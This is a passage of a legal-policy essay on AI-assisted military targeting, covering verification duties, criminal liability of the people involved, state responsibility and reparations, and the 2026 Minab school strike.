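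Bo and Dorsey argue that speed and volume weaken verification in this way even when a person approves every target. They quote a +972 Magazine source who said that officers who abandoned an attack moved straight to the next because there were "another 36,000 waiting". A long list can also encourage people to act when waiting would be better. A later article, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), rejects the idea that decision-support systems are harmless aids, since they can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law leaves to people.

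In response to criticism of the 20-second check, Schmitt argues that reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process. To judge the check fairly, one would need to know how the army produced the output and what it did next.

This answer is reasonable if a later step rechecks whether the man is a fighter. In the officers' account, the later steps, such as finding his home and choosing a bomb, assumed that he was a lawful target. More steps of that kind would not have corrected a mistaken identification. The IDF's stated procedure, however, does include a recheck of his status.

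A high rate of attacks does not prove that nobody checked the targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours in Iran, or one every 69 seconds. If each target needed an hour's review, 52 analysts on duty at all times could have kept up. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war. But Woodcock and Dorsey also report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing each of those for an hour would take 1,000 analysts on duty at all times, or 3,000 in three shifts, which would cancel much of the saving in staff that makes Maven attractive.

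The reason time is short also matters. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes between time pressure caused by the situation and time pressure caused by the speed of AI. If enemy guns are firing, a commander may have a minute to respond. Ezekannagha notes that the law accepts fewer precautions in such a case, and enemy artillery is always a military objective. Attacking a man asleep at home, whom an army has put on a list of thousands, is not comparably urgent.

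Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify a target when the attacker has deliberately shortened the time available. The duty of "constant care" to spare civilians, in Article 57(1), supports this conclusion. It applies throughout military operations, not only when someone approves a strike, so it gives a legal basis for questioning how many nominations an army produces and how many people it assigns to check them.

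Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that fast targeting will change what counts as reasonable. If every army approves targets in a minute, a commander who does the same may seem reasonable. They insist that the legal duties would remain, and the feasibility test gives a reason to agree. Other armies' usual practice does not determine whether another ten minutes of checking would have been practicable and worth the delay.

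### Relying on a tested system

Defenders of these systems can answer that commanders have always relied on work they could not repeat themselves. A commander can use satellite photographs without understanding the satellite's optics, and he may act on a trusted informant's report without meeting the informant. On this view, he may rely on a tested program in the same way, and the law would be unworkable if he had to retrace every calculation.

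Relying on an AI recommendation is like relying on a drone, a sensor or an informant, up to a point. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a Danish report from the Centre for Military Studies, points out that a person still assesses what data from a drone or sensor mean, whereas Lavender takes over part of that assessment. An officer can also ask an informant how he knows something. The report concludes that a commander could not escape culpability for civilian deaths by saying that Gospel had recommended the target. It recommends telling Danish commanders enough about a system's training, testing and risks for them to meet their responsibilities.

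A commander therefore needs to know more than that a system has passed its tests, especially since experiments suggest that being told this can make people defer to the system. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* lists grounds for trusting a system that describes current conditions, including the origin and quality of its data, its performance in different settings, and its calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. These grounds are least helpful when a system produces plans or predictions, so a good record at recognising trucks is little evidence that it can predict what the drivers will do.

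A program's average accuracy can hide the cases where a commander most needs to be careful. If a program marks 1,000 people and is right about 90 per cent of them, it might be right about 98 per cent of the 500 with the highest scores and only 82 per cent of the rest. A man just above the threshold would be much more likely to be a civilian than the average suggests. Testers should report results for each range of scores, and for groups such as police officers and displaced families.

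Tests also have to reflect the place where the army will use the system. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that data about war are scarce and that human behaviour is particularly hard to capture. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not understand well enough. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), armed forces are using AI targeting tools without transparent testing. They may have tested the tools in secret, but then outsiders have no basis for accepting the comparison with a trusted source.

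The commander may have had no part in building or testing the system. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, raises this problem for Australian commanders, who must still answer for the system's recommendations. They will need the test results, the known weaknesses and the conditions of any legal review before an operation, while they still have time to ask for more staff or refuse to use the system for some kinds of target.

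The records must also stay accurate once the system is in use. Ezekannagha proposes that units check their databases and other inputs on a schedule, name a person responsible for the system at each level of command, and train users to recognise faulty inputs. Units should also specify who may change the system's lists of protected sites or the settings it uses to estimate civilian harm. If a unit recorded the date of each change and the reason for it, a commander could check whether the system had changed since it passed the tests.

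For a fixed building, one of the easiest precautions would be to show the date of the last human review beside the recommendation and block the nomination if the review was overdue. An analyst would then have to look at a recent image before anyone could approve the strike. This might take a few minutes, but a building, unlike a rocket launcher, can't be moved in that time.

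## Who can be criminally liable

Suppose an army's software wrongly nominates Karim, the fire-engine driver from the earlier example, as a fighter. An officer looks at the nomination for 20 seconds and approves it, and a pilot bombs the house and kills Karim. The officer has almost certainly failed to verify the target properly, but that failure is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor could consider charging the pilot, the officer, the commander above him, the developer who trained the software and the head of the company that sold it.

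### Intent and knowledge

The obvious charge is the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars. The prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians who were not taking a direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended them to be its object. Bombing the house was an attack and Karim was a civilian, so the trial would mostly be about intention.

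The general rule in Article 30 of the Statute is that the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. Karim's civilian status is a circumstance, so the prosecutor must prove that the accused was aware of it.

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a case in which a drone identifies a vehicle as military and requests its operator's permission to fire. The operator agrees, but the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. Coco concludes that the operator would usually lack the knowledge required for criminal liability, because he believed the drone's identification. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal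 responsibility for war crimes*, describes the same gap in criminal responsibility whether an algorithm acts or a human relies on one.

Other courts and national laws may require less. The table applies four standards to the officer who approved the strike, assuming the software is wrong about one person in ten.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Effect of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
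| Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute) | The officer knew Karim was a civilian and meant to have him attacked | Not enough alone, because he could still believe Karim was a fighter |
| Recklessness (Yugoslavia tribunal and some national laws) | He realised Karim might be a civilian and accepted the risk | Strong evidence if he knew the rate |
| Negligence (only if a national law provides for it) | A reasonable officer would have recognised the risk | Useful even if he did not know the rate but should have |
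| Strict liability (a proposal) | He approved the attack | Irrelevant to guilt |

### The dispute about recklessness

The case for including recklessness starts from Additional Protocol I, which makes wilfully attacking civilians a grave breach. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, someone acts wilfully if he is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach when it tried the generals Stanislav Galić and Pavle Strugar.

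Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute and SIPRI, argued for a similar reading of the ICC's rules in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). Someone who uses AI to choose targets may not want to kill civilians but may knowingly accept the risk of doing so. Bo thought that the crime should cover some of this risk-taking, including *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a result as possible and goes ahead anyway.

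Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires awareness that a consequence *will* occur. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read this as close to certainty, which excludes *dolus eventualis* (foreseeing a possible consequence and accepting the risk). Later judgments in the cases of Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda were somewhat less restrictive, accepting that the indiscriminate nature of an attack can help to prove an intention to attack civilians. Coco points out that the accused must still have known, at least, that civilians were in the area.

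The ICRC's definition also covers too much if read literally. It would include a pilot who is 99 per cent sure of a target, because he accepts the possibility that it is civilian. Criminal codes usually deal with this by punishing only unjustified risks. A prosecutor would then have to prove both that the officer knew about the one-in-ten chance of error and that he had no good reason to take it. In Karim's case the second part would be fairly easy to prove, because the army could have spent another ten minutes on the file with little disadvantage. It would be much harder if Karim had seemed to be aiming a rocket launcher.

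Even a recklessness standard might not cover many officers. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), Bo herself concluded that people working with machines would often not meet the lower standards, because automation changes how they perceive risk. An officer who trusts the software completely may never consider that it could be wrong about Karim. In that case he has not accepted a risk, while a colleague who noticed the danger and went ahead could be guilty.

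Legislators could avoid this result by making negligence a crime in such cases, perhaps with shorter sentences, as Coco suggests. He cites early studies in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, though later reviewers were less sure of the effect. He also reports a proposal by the legal scholar Jens Ohlin for a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, which would let a court convict the officer without calling him an intentional killer of civilians. It would not cover the officer who never thought about the risk, unless recklessness included risks that a person fails to notice.

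### Mistake of fact

The officer would argue that he made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32, such a mistake excludes responsibility if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. An officer who foolishly believed everything on the screen can therefore use this defence, although judges may doubt that he really believed something that no sensible person would have believed.

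Whether the officer intended to attack a civilian also depends on what he was mistaken about. He did if he thought he was approving an attack on one civilian and the bomb killed another, but not if he thought Karim was a fighter.

A known error rate weakens this defence, but perhaps less than it seems to. Discussing Lavender, Bo (2024) wrote in *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* that a 10 per cent error rate makes it unlikely that a defendant could credibly claim ignorance of the "potential civilian status of some targets". This is convincing, but the officer can accept that some targets were potentially civilian and still say he honestly believed Karim was one of the nine in ten correctly identified. If the court requires knowledge of Karim's actual status, the average error rate does not prove that the officer had it. If recklessness is enough, and somebody had told the officer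 the rate, he has admitted a good part of the prosecutor's case.

The error rate is stronger evidence against a commander who approves a long list, because he can be practically certain that it includes civilians, as in the earlier example of 100 names. A prosecutor could argue that attacks on civilians would then occur "in the ordinary course of events". Scholars disagree about whether such certainty is enough for this crime. According to Coco, Héctor Olásolo would hold liable someone who accepts the attack on civilians as a necessary consequence of his main aim, while Kai Ambos would require the attack to be aimed at harming civilians.

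It is hard to convict a commander solely because he was certain that the target list contained mistakes. A general who orders 10,000 strikes with an error rate of 1 per cent can expect about 100 mistakes, however careful his staff are. If expecting them were enough for guilt, nearly every large air campaign would make its commander a war criminal. A prosecutor would need to show more, such as that the commander knew which group the software kept getting wrong and left those people on the list.

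Bo identifies another possible use for the error rate, as evidence that an attack was indiscriminate. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker makes no serious effort to distinguish civilians from fighters. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, but the ICC has treated such attacks as attacks on civilians. A practice of bombing from a list without examining anyone on it might qualify. A policy that told all officers not to open the files would be stronger evidence than one officer's short look at Karim's file.

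Prosecutors would need a different charge if the software had identified the target correctly but the bomb had killed too many other people. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, whom AI had helped to locate through his intercepted calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. People in the military had reportedly warned that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The relevant crime is launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under the ICC's rules, the accused must actually have made that value judgement, so an officer who left it to a program might escape conviction.

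### The pilot and the approver

The pilot has a strong defence. He carried out the attack himself, but headquarters had told him that a fighter was in the house and he had no file to check. His position would be different if he had seen a fire engine outside, recognised Karim as its driver, realised that headquarters had made a mistake and dropped the bomb anyway, because he would then have known he was attacking a civilian.

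To hold the officer liable, a prosecutor would first have to establish that approving a strike counts as directing an attack. Coco assumes that it does, which is reasonable when the strike cannot go ahead without the approval.

The length of the 20 seconds then matters less than what happened during them. If the officer saw a duty roster proving that Karim was at the fire station and approved the strike anyway, the nomination would not protect him. If he suspected a mistake and kept the file closed so that he could later deny knowing, the prosecutor could argue that he was wilfully blind. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading the Statute's knowledge requirement to include wilful blindness, but Coco found no ICC judgment that does so, and the officer might still lack intent. If he simply believed the software, the ICC would probably have to acquit him.

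Chatham House, the London policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion in a paper on cyber-enabled crimes. It considers an operator who receives an AI-generated list of military networks, has little time and cannot check how the system produced it. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be liable, because he neither intended nor foresaw the result. The argument is weaker for an officer who knew the error rate, since he could foresee mistakes without knowing where they were.

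### The commander

A commander may be guilty even if the officer who approved the strike is innocent. Suppose the commander knows that Karim is only a fireman, but wants him dead because of a quarrel and leaves his name on the list. The officer then approves the strike in good faith. Article 25(3)(a) covers indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

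Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks a commander cannot commit a crime through the software in this sense, because software is an instrument and not a person. Someone who deliberately uses it to kill a civilian commits the crime directly, as he would by pulling a trigger. The commander is a perpetrator on either view, so the label makes little difference to him.

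Ordering is a separate form of liability under Article 25(3)(b). A commander who tells officers to approve every name, even those they know to be wrong, is ordering crimes. Demanding more targets is not, by itself, ordering a crime. Bo asks whether leaders who pushed for as many targets as possible could be liable for contributing to crimes. A prosecutor would need evidence connecting the pressure to particular crimes and showing what the leaders expected to happen.

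If liability for ordering a crime depends on the subordinate's guilt, the officer's honest mistake could also defeat this charge. Ambos classifies ordering as a form of indirect perpetration, which would avoid the problem. But the commander would still need the intent and knowledge that the crime requires.

When a commander gave no criminal order, a prosecutor would turn to superior responsibility, which is liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Article 28 requires proof of the following:

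- A subordinate committed a crime.
- The superior had effective control over that person, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime.
- A military commander knew about the crime or should have known. A civilian leader must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.
- The superior did not take the necessary and reasonable measures available.

ICC judges have also disagreed about whether the superior's failure must have contributed to the crime.

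Under Article 28, a commander can be liable for crimes that the commander should have known about, which is a much easier standard to meet than intent, but a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the officer honestly believed that Karim was a fighter, he committed no crime under the Rome Statute, and the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one, even after letting officers approve names in 20 seconds. The error rate does not change this, because it is evidence of mistakes and not of crimes. If recklessness were enough for the officer, which is disputed, his approval might be a crime, and a commander who knew both the error rate and how little officers checked could be liable for allowing it.

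This question could come before the ICC. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants allege, among other things, that the two men are responsible as civilian superiors for attacks on civilians in Gaza. Bo thought the case might lead the court to examine AI targeting for the first time, but she called this speculative. The court would have to find that human subordinates had committed crimes, and then ask whether the two leaders knew about them, perhaps partly from the software's error rate.

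### Why software is not a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy would avoid the need for a guilty officer by treating Gospel and Lavender as "digital subordinates". They reason that commanders must train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline those who commit them. Testing software and stopping it when it goes wrong are plausible counterparts to the first two duties. Nobody can meaningfully discipline a program, so they would have commanders discipline the humans responsible for it. Their proposal would give commanders a reason to find out how their software works, and judges could adopt it without a new treaty.

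Article 28 requires a crime, not just a bad result. Lavender cannot intend to attack a civilian, so it cannot commit the crime of attacking civilians. Coco adds that controlling a weapon or an algorithm is different from controlling people, who can understand an order and refuse it. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that the software has no agency or intent, so it is hard to see whose crime the commander failed to prevent.

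Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias answer this objection by arguing that "crime" in this context could mean a prohibited act, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. A commander's duty to step in can arise before a subordinate has completed every element of a crime, and they think this shows the subordinate's guilt is not essential. Coco finds the idea attractive but notes that no court has adopted it. It also works best if superior responsibility is an offence of neglecting one's duty, whereas many lawyers regard it as a way of sharing responsibility for someone else's crime.

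Changing the law openly would be safer than treating a database as a subordinate. States could create an offence of fielding a targeting system without reasonable safeguards, with a penalty that fits negligence. Commanders would then know in advance what the law required of them.

### The developer

The developer may have made the mistake that killed Karim by carelessly including civil defence workers among the fighters in the training data, but carelessness is not enough for criminal liability at the ICC. If he included them because he wanted the army to bomb them, he could be a perpetrator himself. Coco gives a comparable example of a specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it attacks civilians. The specialist could be guilty if a court accepted that corrupting the data counted as an attack.

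The developer of an AI targeting system could also be a co-perpetrator with an analyst who hides its errors and a general who approves the strikes. ICC judges require a common plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime, and an essential contribution from each person. A programmer who finished work on the system years earlier and has never met the officers using it will rarely satisfy these requirements.

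Some writers want to hold such people liable through joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed for groups with a shared criminal plan. Its widest form makes members liable even for unplanned crimes that were a foreseeable result of the plan. Scharf and Bazzy object that the doctrine is not strict liability, that it has a weak basis in customary law and that the ICC has not applied this form. The doctrine would not cover the developer in Karim's case, because building software to find fighters is not a criminal plan.

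Prosecutors may also look first at the user. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control* cites a fatal crash in Arizona involving a self-driving Uber car. Prosecutors ended the criminal investigation of the company in March 2019, which Bo sees as part of a tendency to place responsibility mainly on users.

### Company executives

The ICC can try the head of a company but not the company itself. *Of Code and Consequence*, an article on AI and incitement to genocide, notes that a proposal that conflicted with this rule failed during the drafting of the Statute, and it cites the Zyklon B case as an example of industrialists being held personally responsible. In that 1946 case, a British military court convicted a firm's owner and his deputy of supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners. Zyklon B was sold as a pesticide, so their guilt did not depend on its being a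 weapon.

An executive who supplies targeting software might be charged with aiding a crime. Article 25(3)(c) covers someone who provides the means for a crime, but only if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Suppose an executive learns that an army is deliberately using his software to bomb firemen, and he renews the contract because it is profitable. He knows he is helping, but his purpose may be only to make money. Chatham House expects this requirement to protect many technology executives, though perhaps not one who builds a system to serve a regime's criminal policies.

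Customary international law appears to require less. Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone convicted people of aiding crimes if they knew they were assisting and their help had a substantial effect. The helper could be far away and did not need to have agreed on a plan with the perpetrators. A court applying this standard could convict the executive who renewed the contract. National laws also differ. In the United Kingdom, according to Chatham House, an accomplice must intend to assist but can be indifferent to whether the crime happens.

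Another provision of the Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d), sets a lower standard. It covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. A contributor who knows the group intends to commit the crime can be liable without sharing that aim. The ICC convicted Katanga under this provision in 2014 for his part in an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy think the case could support prosecuting developers and procurement officers who knowingly contribute to dangerous AI operations.

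The comparison works for a supplier whose customer has set out to attack civilians, but it is much weaker if the customer makes mistakes, even frequent ones. A targeting unit that wants to kill fighters and carelessly kills Karim does not have a common purpose to commit a crime. A supplier who knows that its software is risky also does not necessarily know that its users intend to attack civilians.

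Both provisions on assistance also require a crime by someone else. If everyone in the army honestly thought Karim was a fighter, the executive assisted no crime, whatever he knew about the software's weaknesses. His knowledge could matter more if he deliberately used the army's ignorance to have Karim killed, but that would be perpetration rather than aiding.

Whether suppliers can be criminally liable is still debated. *Contemporary accomplices*, an October 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, considered whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*, published the same month, pointed out that suppliers may have to monitor, update and refine their products while armies are using them. This could make it easier to prove that a supplier knew how its product was being used. An executive who sold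 a program in 2023 might not have known how the army would use it, but could not claim the same ignorance about updates approved after reading reports of deliberate attacks on firemen.

A company's restrictions could also be evidence of what its executives intended. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI allowed some defence work and then clarified that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting, and warns that companies can revise such limits. A company's decision to drop a limit would not prove that its executives wanted to help with war crimes, and an executive who knew that a customer was ignoring a limit could not rely on it for protection.

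### The same case under each classification

So far in this case, the software has been a decision aid. The table shows how each person's position changes if the software is in effect the decision-maker, a means of warfare or an autonomous weapon. The elements of the crime stay the same.

| Person | In effect the decision-maker | Means of warfare | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | No change | No change | There may be no pilot |
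| Approver | Harder to prove that he knew Karim was a civilian | A legal review may prove that he had a warning | No approver; attention moves to whoever activated the weapon or could have stopped it |
| Commander | His choices about staffing and checks matter more | The review may prove that he knew the risk | He may have activated it himself; Article 28 still needs a human subordinate's crime |
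| Developer | No change in what the prosecutor must prove | Test results in the review may help prove knowledge | No change in what the prosecutor must prove |
| Executive | No change in what the prosecutor must prove | "Providing the means" does not depend on Article 36 | No change in what the prosecutor must prove |

Calling the software the decision-maker does not make it a defendant, and may help the officer who used it more than it hurts him. His lawyer could argue that the army did not give him the time or information to recognise a civilian. The prosecutor would then look at the commander who set up the work that way, but would still have to prove the commander's own guilt.

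Autonomous weapons bring the biggest change because they may remove both the approver and the pilot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous weapons have killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He calls for rules that depend less heavily on individual intent.

If someone is supervising the weapon, a prosecutor could ask why he did not stop it. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. An operator who sees the bus, has a duty to intervene and deliberately lets the attack continue is in a very different position from one who does not notice the danger, much as an approver who recognises Karim as a fireman differs from one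 who does not. Failing to stop an attack may differ legally from approving one, because the prosecutor then has to establish that the operator had a duty to act.

Classifying the software as a means of warfare mostly affects the evidence. Suppose it leads to a legal review, and the reviewers warn that the program often marks firemen as fighters. A commander who reads the warning and keeps using the program without extra checks can hardly claim that Karim's death was unforeseeable. In a court that accepts recklessness, the review could decide the case. At the ICC, it would show that he knew of a general risk to firemen, but the prosecutor would still need to prove he had the intent and knowledge required for an attack on civilians.

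Each person involved may also have known too little to be criminally liable. The developer knew what was in the training data, the commander knew the error rate, and the officer had access to Karim's file. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recommends treating such failures as errors of a whole system of people and machines. This is a good way to investigate what went wrong, but a criminal court cannot attribute the combined knowledge of three people to one of them.

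A log of what each person opened could show whether the knowledge was divided in this way. If it showed that the officer spent 15 of his 20 seconds on the duty roster that placed Karim at the fire station, he would find it much harder to say that he had simply believed the software.

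## What states owe when an attack goes wrong

The state whose army bombed Karim's house may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone of killing him. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and courts treat most of those articles as customary law.

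### Attribution, breach and reparation

The conduct of a state's armed forces is attributable to the state, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and Additional Protocol I both make a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

The state is responsible however the software is classified. If it was an autonomous weapon, the army launched it; if it was a decision aid, an officer acted on its advice; and if it was in effect the decision-maker, the army chose to run its attacks that way. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also says that state responsibility applies whether or not a force uses AI. A private engineer who runs the software at headquarters is a harder case, because a company is not part of the state. But his conduct also counts as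 the state's if he acts on its instructions, and the army still made the decision to bomb the house.

To establish a breach, a claimant has to show that the state failed to do what the law required, such as taking every feasible step to verify that Karim was a fighter. The claimant does not have to prove that any officer was guilty of a crime. Even if the developer, the commander and the approver each knew too little to be guilty, the state had the information through the three of them together and did not use it.

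If the software was a means of warfare and the state skipped a required legal review, the state would have committed a separate breach. That breach would add to what the state owes for Karim's death only if a review would probably have prevented the strike.

A state that has committed a wrongful act owes full reparation for the injury. Nobody can restore a life, so in practice this means compensation, together with what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology. The state may also have to promise changes to prevent a repetition. Traditionally it owes this to the injured state and not to the victims, so a family may depend on its own government to bring a claim and pass on the money.

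### Mistakes that break no rule

State responsibility doesn't generally require fault, but several of the rules on attacks include a standard of care. Some lawyers argue that attacking a civilian by mistake is a breach even if the mistake was reasonable. States generally disagree. In their view, the state owes Karim's family nothing if its staff checked his file properly and were still deceived.

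Two families on the same street could therefore suffer identical losses and only one of them have a claim, depending on how carefully the attacker had read a targeting file that neither family will ever see.

A state may owe much more if it started the war illegally. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for any direct loss that resulted from the invasion, and a UN commission awarded about $52 billion. Under that approach, a state is liable even for losses from strikes it carried out carefully. But the Council could impose this liability because no permanent member vetoed it.

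### Heller and Bo on machine mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap that machines create. Marta Bo, who has also written on the criminal liability of AI users, replied in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025).

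1. A soldier who honestly takes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime. Nor does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions.
2. War therefore already includes deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible.
3. Autonomous weapons make this worse only if they produce a larger gap than human soldiers do.
4. They should misidentify fewer targets, because they are free of human emotions and cognitive biases.
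5. The gap is therefore a weak reason to oppose them.

The third step is ambiguous because a gap can be larger as a share of attacks or in total. Suppose soldiers misidentify ten of every 100 targets and a machine misidentifies five. If the machine lets an army attack 1,000 targets instead of 100, mistakes rise from ten to 50. Heller's argument works for the rate, but the families of the dead would care about the total.

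Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks people often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how a force chooses its targets. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility gets lost among the people involved in a strike. The specialist who estimated the casualties blames the commander for demanding a low figure, and the commander blames the intelligence.

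Bo also doubts that anyone can compare machines with people in the way Heller's fourth step requires. Armed forces mostly use AI together with people, and they publish few statistics on human error. Just Security does report one comparison, in which an early version of Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. So a comparison is possible for a narrow task, but Bo is right about combined use. The military has analysts look at what Maven has already labelled, and these figures don't predict how often they would then identify a tank correctly.

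Bo proposes examining the errors of the whole system of people and machines. She draws on Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier features of the system made it unavoidable. An officer with 20 seconds and no access to the file is a plausible example. Bo warns that courts may otherwise blame whoever was nearest, as happened to pilots in some aviation accidents after automation had taken over much of the flying.

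Bo expects criminal law to shift towards failures of supervision and risks that people should have foreseen. This would catch more careless commanders, but state responsibility is better suited than criminal law to examining the whole system. The state employs most of the people involved, chooses the software and sets the workload, so it is fair to hold it responsible for their combined actions. It still owes compensation only if those combined actions broke a rule.

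### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed making states pay for serious harm to civilians from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war. In *War Torts* (2022) she wrote, in a line Bo quotes, that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap". Her proposal is an international version of a tort, a wrong for which the victim can claim money in a civil court.

Karim's family would then have to prove only that the state's attack killed him. They would not need the software's training data or a log of the officer's 20 seconds, which they could hardly obtain. The state would also have a financial reason to be careful. If it had to pay $500,000 for each civilian death and an analyst cost $100 an hour, an extra hour on each of 1,000 names would cost $100,000, so the state would save money if the extra work prevented a single death.

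A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside the law of war crimes, so paying would not make an unlawful attack lawful. At present, a state that attacks carelessly often pays nothing, which deters carelessness no better than a fee would.

The objection that the rule would also burden states that fight justly is harder to answer. A country defending itself against invasion would owe money for every civilian it killed in careful, lawful attacks, and an enemy could increase the amount by hiding among civilians. Such a country might accept a duty to pay for mistaken attacks but not for all incidental deaths, and then somebody would again have to decide whether an attack was a mistake. A body would also have to assess claims and, in a joint campaign, establish which state had fired.

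A no-fault system would need the consent of the states that bomb most, and they have the least reason to give it. They do sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal responsibility, and the families received no finding of wrongdoing. A no-fault system could make that outcome more common, so it would need a separate duty to investigate.

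### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor puts the toll at 156, including 120 pupils. Some press reports still give 168 or 175, but the prosecutor lowered the earlier official figure of 168 in April after detailed investigations.

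The evidence that the United States carried out the attack is strong. Weapons experts identified a missile filmed striking beside the school as a Tomahawk, which only US forces used in the war. In March an official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump had first blamed Iran. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

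The school building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by October 2016 and that the school had a football pitch by 2017. The school also had a website. A preliminary US inquiry found that the military had probably used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had likely not updated them because Iran's navy was not a top priority for it, and it had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

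The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that the users ignored the warnings for "expediency". If this is true, it changes the case a good deal, because the users had a reason to check the intelligence again.

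The role of AI is less clear. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had a role, US Central Command declined to say. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people instead, according to a Semafor report summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). But Bloomberg later reported that the site was among Maven's first-day recommendations, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on AI.

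These accounts can all be true, since staff may have trusted an old record because it came from Maven. Calling this "human error, not AI" would leave out how the software influenced them.

*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That would be consistent with Maven having recommended the school based on bad data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. His answer may well be honest, but it means that a model's supplier cannot vouch for how the military used it.

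Whether the United States broke the law does not depend on resolving this. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, called the attack unlawful and asked for it to be investigated as a potential war crime. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that this recklessness made the attack a war crime.

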